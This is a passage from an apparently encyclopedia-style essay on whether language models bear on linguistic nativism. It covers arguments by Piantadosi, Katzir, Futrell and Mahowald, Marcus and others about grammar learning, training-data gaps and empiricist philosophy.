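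He also says that models cannot tell an unlikely sentence from an ungrammatical one. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) gives an example of the problem. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes the ungrammatical sentence about 64 times as probable. This happens because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that rare words and odd meanings also affect people's reading times and grammaticality judgments. Minimal pairs can control for this in tests of both people and models.

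Evidence from inside the networks bears more directly on what they know. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states. The model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using that information, not merely storing it. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. By his definition, a speaker tacitly knows a rule if a single inner state explains all the cases that fit the rule, instead of a separate state for each case.

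However, a model could have tacit knowledge of a rule that people do not use, and researchers cannot directly observe which rules people do use. Piantadosi makes use of this uncertainty. He thinks speakers do not turn statements into questions, so a child never has to learn which "is" to move. According to the encyclopedia, he then needs another explanation for the facts that led linguists to propose such rules, including islands. He suggests that word frequency, memory and the demands of conversation explain islands well. If he is right, children have less grammar to learn than nativists assumed.

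Bolhuis and colleagues reject the comparison in principle because they think human language is a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way. In their view, language models work with the probabilities of strings of words, while the mind builds structures of thought by combining smaller ones. Futrell and Mahowald object that a system trained on strings may still come to represent something else. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they know only about sounds. Probabilities and phrases are also compatible. A grammar could form a noun phrase from "the" plus a noun 70 percent of the time, and from "the" plus a noun and a clause the other 30 percent. It would build every sentence out of phrases and also assign it a probability. So experiments are needed to find out whether a given network has learned phrases.

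### From the data gap to inborn grammar

Nativists also argue from the amount of text that language models need:

1. Neural networks without inborn grammar need far more language than a child hears.
2. Any other learner without inborn grammar would need about as much as they do.
3. Children learn from much less.
4. So children have inborn grammar.

Katzir reasons along these lines when he concludes that children must be "suitably biased" in ways that language models are not. The second step is the weak one because it generalizes from the networks engineers have built to every possible learner. The gap in data has at least three possible explanations, and only one is that the networks lack inborn structure.

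That explanation does fit a shift in nativist objections that Piantadosi finds suspicious. He complains that nativists used to call learning impossible, then objected that models learn too well because they can learn impossible languages, and now object that models need too much data. The last two objections are consistent, because a learner that allows for too many possible languages will be able to learn strange ones and may need more evidence to settle on the right one.

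But it may not need much more. Piantadosi points out that a single yes-or-no fact can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, 20 facts are enough to pick one grammar out of a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. This works only if the learner keeps track of all the candidates and each fact divides them. "Is the man happy?" does not divide the two question rules, because it fits both.

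Models may also fall short because their input is poorer than children's. Piantadosi suspects that models need most of their text to learn about meaning and the world, which children learn about in other ways. He suspects that grammar alone takes much less. He cites a finding that models trained on 10 to 100 million words capture most features of syntax, and he predicted that child-sized training sets would be enough "with small architectural tweaks". Later experiments support his prediction for some syntactic islands but not for questions with a clause inside the subject. These experiments used minimal pairs, so a lack of knowledge about the world is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

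The learning method could also be at fault. Chomsky once said that a child could not learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, because that would mean setting ten every second. Piantadosi replies that a network can adjust all its weights at once in response to a single sentence. This answers Chomsky's calculation, but the usual method of adjusting the weights may still be inefficient, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Katzir's own group.

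They studied strings such as aabbbccddd, which has as many c's as a's and as many d's as b's. Networks trained in the usual way did badly on patterns of this sort. The researchers then tried choosing networks by a different standard, called minimum description length:

total length = length of the network's description + length of the data when the network is used to encode it

The best network is the one with the smallest total when the length of its own description is added to the length of the data encoded with its help. A network that memorizes its examples needs a long description, and one that ignores the pattern leaves the data long, so this standard favors a network that has found the rule. Networks chosen this way perfectly solved patterns that the usual method had failed to learn. These are toy languages, and nobody has trained a large model on English in this way. Still, the networks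 improved when the researchers changed the standard for choosing them, and that standard is not a rule of grammar. Some of the difference between children and language models could have a similar cause.

In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* (May 2022), Marcus used the failures of language models to argue against Locke. He wrote that no slate is truly blank but that models like GPT-3 come about as close as is feasible. He called them "an embarrassment to Locke's conjecture" because, in his view, they had immense experience and still failed to understand the world. His examples included a huge model that got only 80 percent of simple three-digit sums right. If such systems had worked out how language relates to the world, he said, they would have been "enormous evidence in favor of Locke's Empiricism".

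The examples are out of date, since Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or beaten people on tests of advanced mathematics and graduate-level science. But this success does not show that Locke was right either, because neither GPT-3 nor its successors had the experience he was writing about. He would have expected a machine trained only on text to use "blue" without any idea of blue. Marcus makes much the same complaint about GPT-3, so its failure on this point is consistent with what Locke said.

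### Positions between the extremes

Futrell and Mahowald reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to the study of language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. In their reply to 25 commentaries, they say the models are evidence against the belief that innate biases must be "narrowly linguistic and categorically hard", but not against innate biases in general. Large networks can fit an enormous range of patterns, including random ones, and still generalize well, so their soft preferences among those patterns matter more than the limits on what they can represent. Futrell and Mahowald even allow that people's soft preferences may be inborn and specific to language.

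Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz objected that every learner has hard limits, since no learner can consider a rule that is impossible to compute, and that a bias belonging to one kind of network is specific by definition. Futrell and Mahowald rightly replied that if "hard" and "specific" mean this, they apply to every learner and don't distinguish one from another. But their own claim goes beyond the evidence. The networks that learned the most grammar were trained on far more language than a child encounters, and nobody has yet shown that soft and general biases are enough for a learner with a child's experience.

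Millière and Buckner claim less. They think language models cast doubt on the idea that syntax is not learnable from data "even in principle", but do not directly challenge the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is about the data children get. For evidence on that argument, they look to small models, whose training text researchers can control.

Buckner's moderate empiricism accepts inborn abilities but not inborn concepts. In 2018, as King reports, he argued that the networks used to recognize images vindicate Hume's account of how people get abstract ideas. Each layer of such a network transforms the picture a little. Two chairs seen from different angles start out as very different patterns of pixels, but by the last layers the patterns are similar. This could explain how a mind forming a general idea knows which details to drop, a question Locke left open. The network learns to discount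 the angle because the angle does not help it tell chairs from tables. However, engineers usually labeled the training pictures, so the labels helped determine which details the network dropped.

The same networks are built to check every part of the picture for each feature. Buckner can count this as an ability, since it contains no concept of a chair. The distinction between inborn abilities and inborn concepts is harder to draw for grammar. In the only network that passed both of McCoy and colleagues' tests, the calculations followed the phrase structure of each sentence. Nobody had written a rule of grammar into it, but a nativist could reasonably call that arrangement a piece of universal grammar. If moderate empiricists accepted it as one more ability, they and the nativists would have little left to disagree about. To keep their view about language distinct, moderate empiricists have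 to add that the inborn abilities also serve other kinds of learning.

King defends what Quine called externalized empiricism. Quine wanted to use only what others can observe and test to explain how people get from the stimulation of their senses to scientific knowledge. On this view, empiricists may credit a child with any inborn equipment that experiments reveal. Quine thought that children are born with a sense of which things are more alike, and that natural selection has given everyone roughly the same one. Chomsky objected that a sense of similarity could not explain how people learn a language. Quine answered that he had called it necessary for learning a language but had never claimed it was sufficient.

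King concludes that language models are irrelevant to how people learn, because the models need much more language than people do and because children attach their first words to things they can perceive. These differences are a good reason not to treat a model as a small child, but they don't make models irrelevant to claims about every possible learner. King himself allows that a machine would be a fair test if a philosopher argued, as Kant would have, that any mind needs inborn machinery for particular subjects.

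Externalized empiricism has its own difficulty, because an empiricist of this kind would have to agree with Chomsky about what is inborn if experiments showed that children are born with rules that serve only grammar. King seems content with that. He finds the distinction between rationalist and empiricist designs less and less useful, and would rather that people who want to build a machine with general intelligence follow whatever science learns about the human mind.
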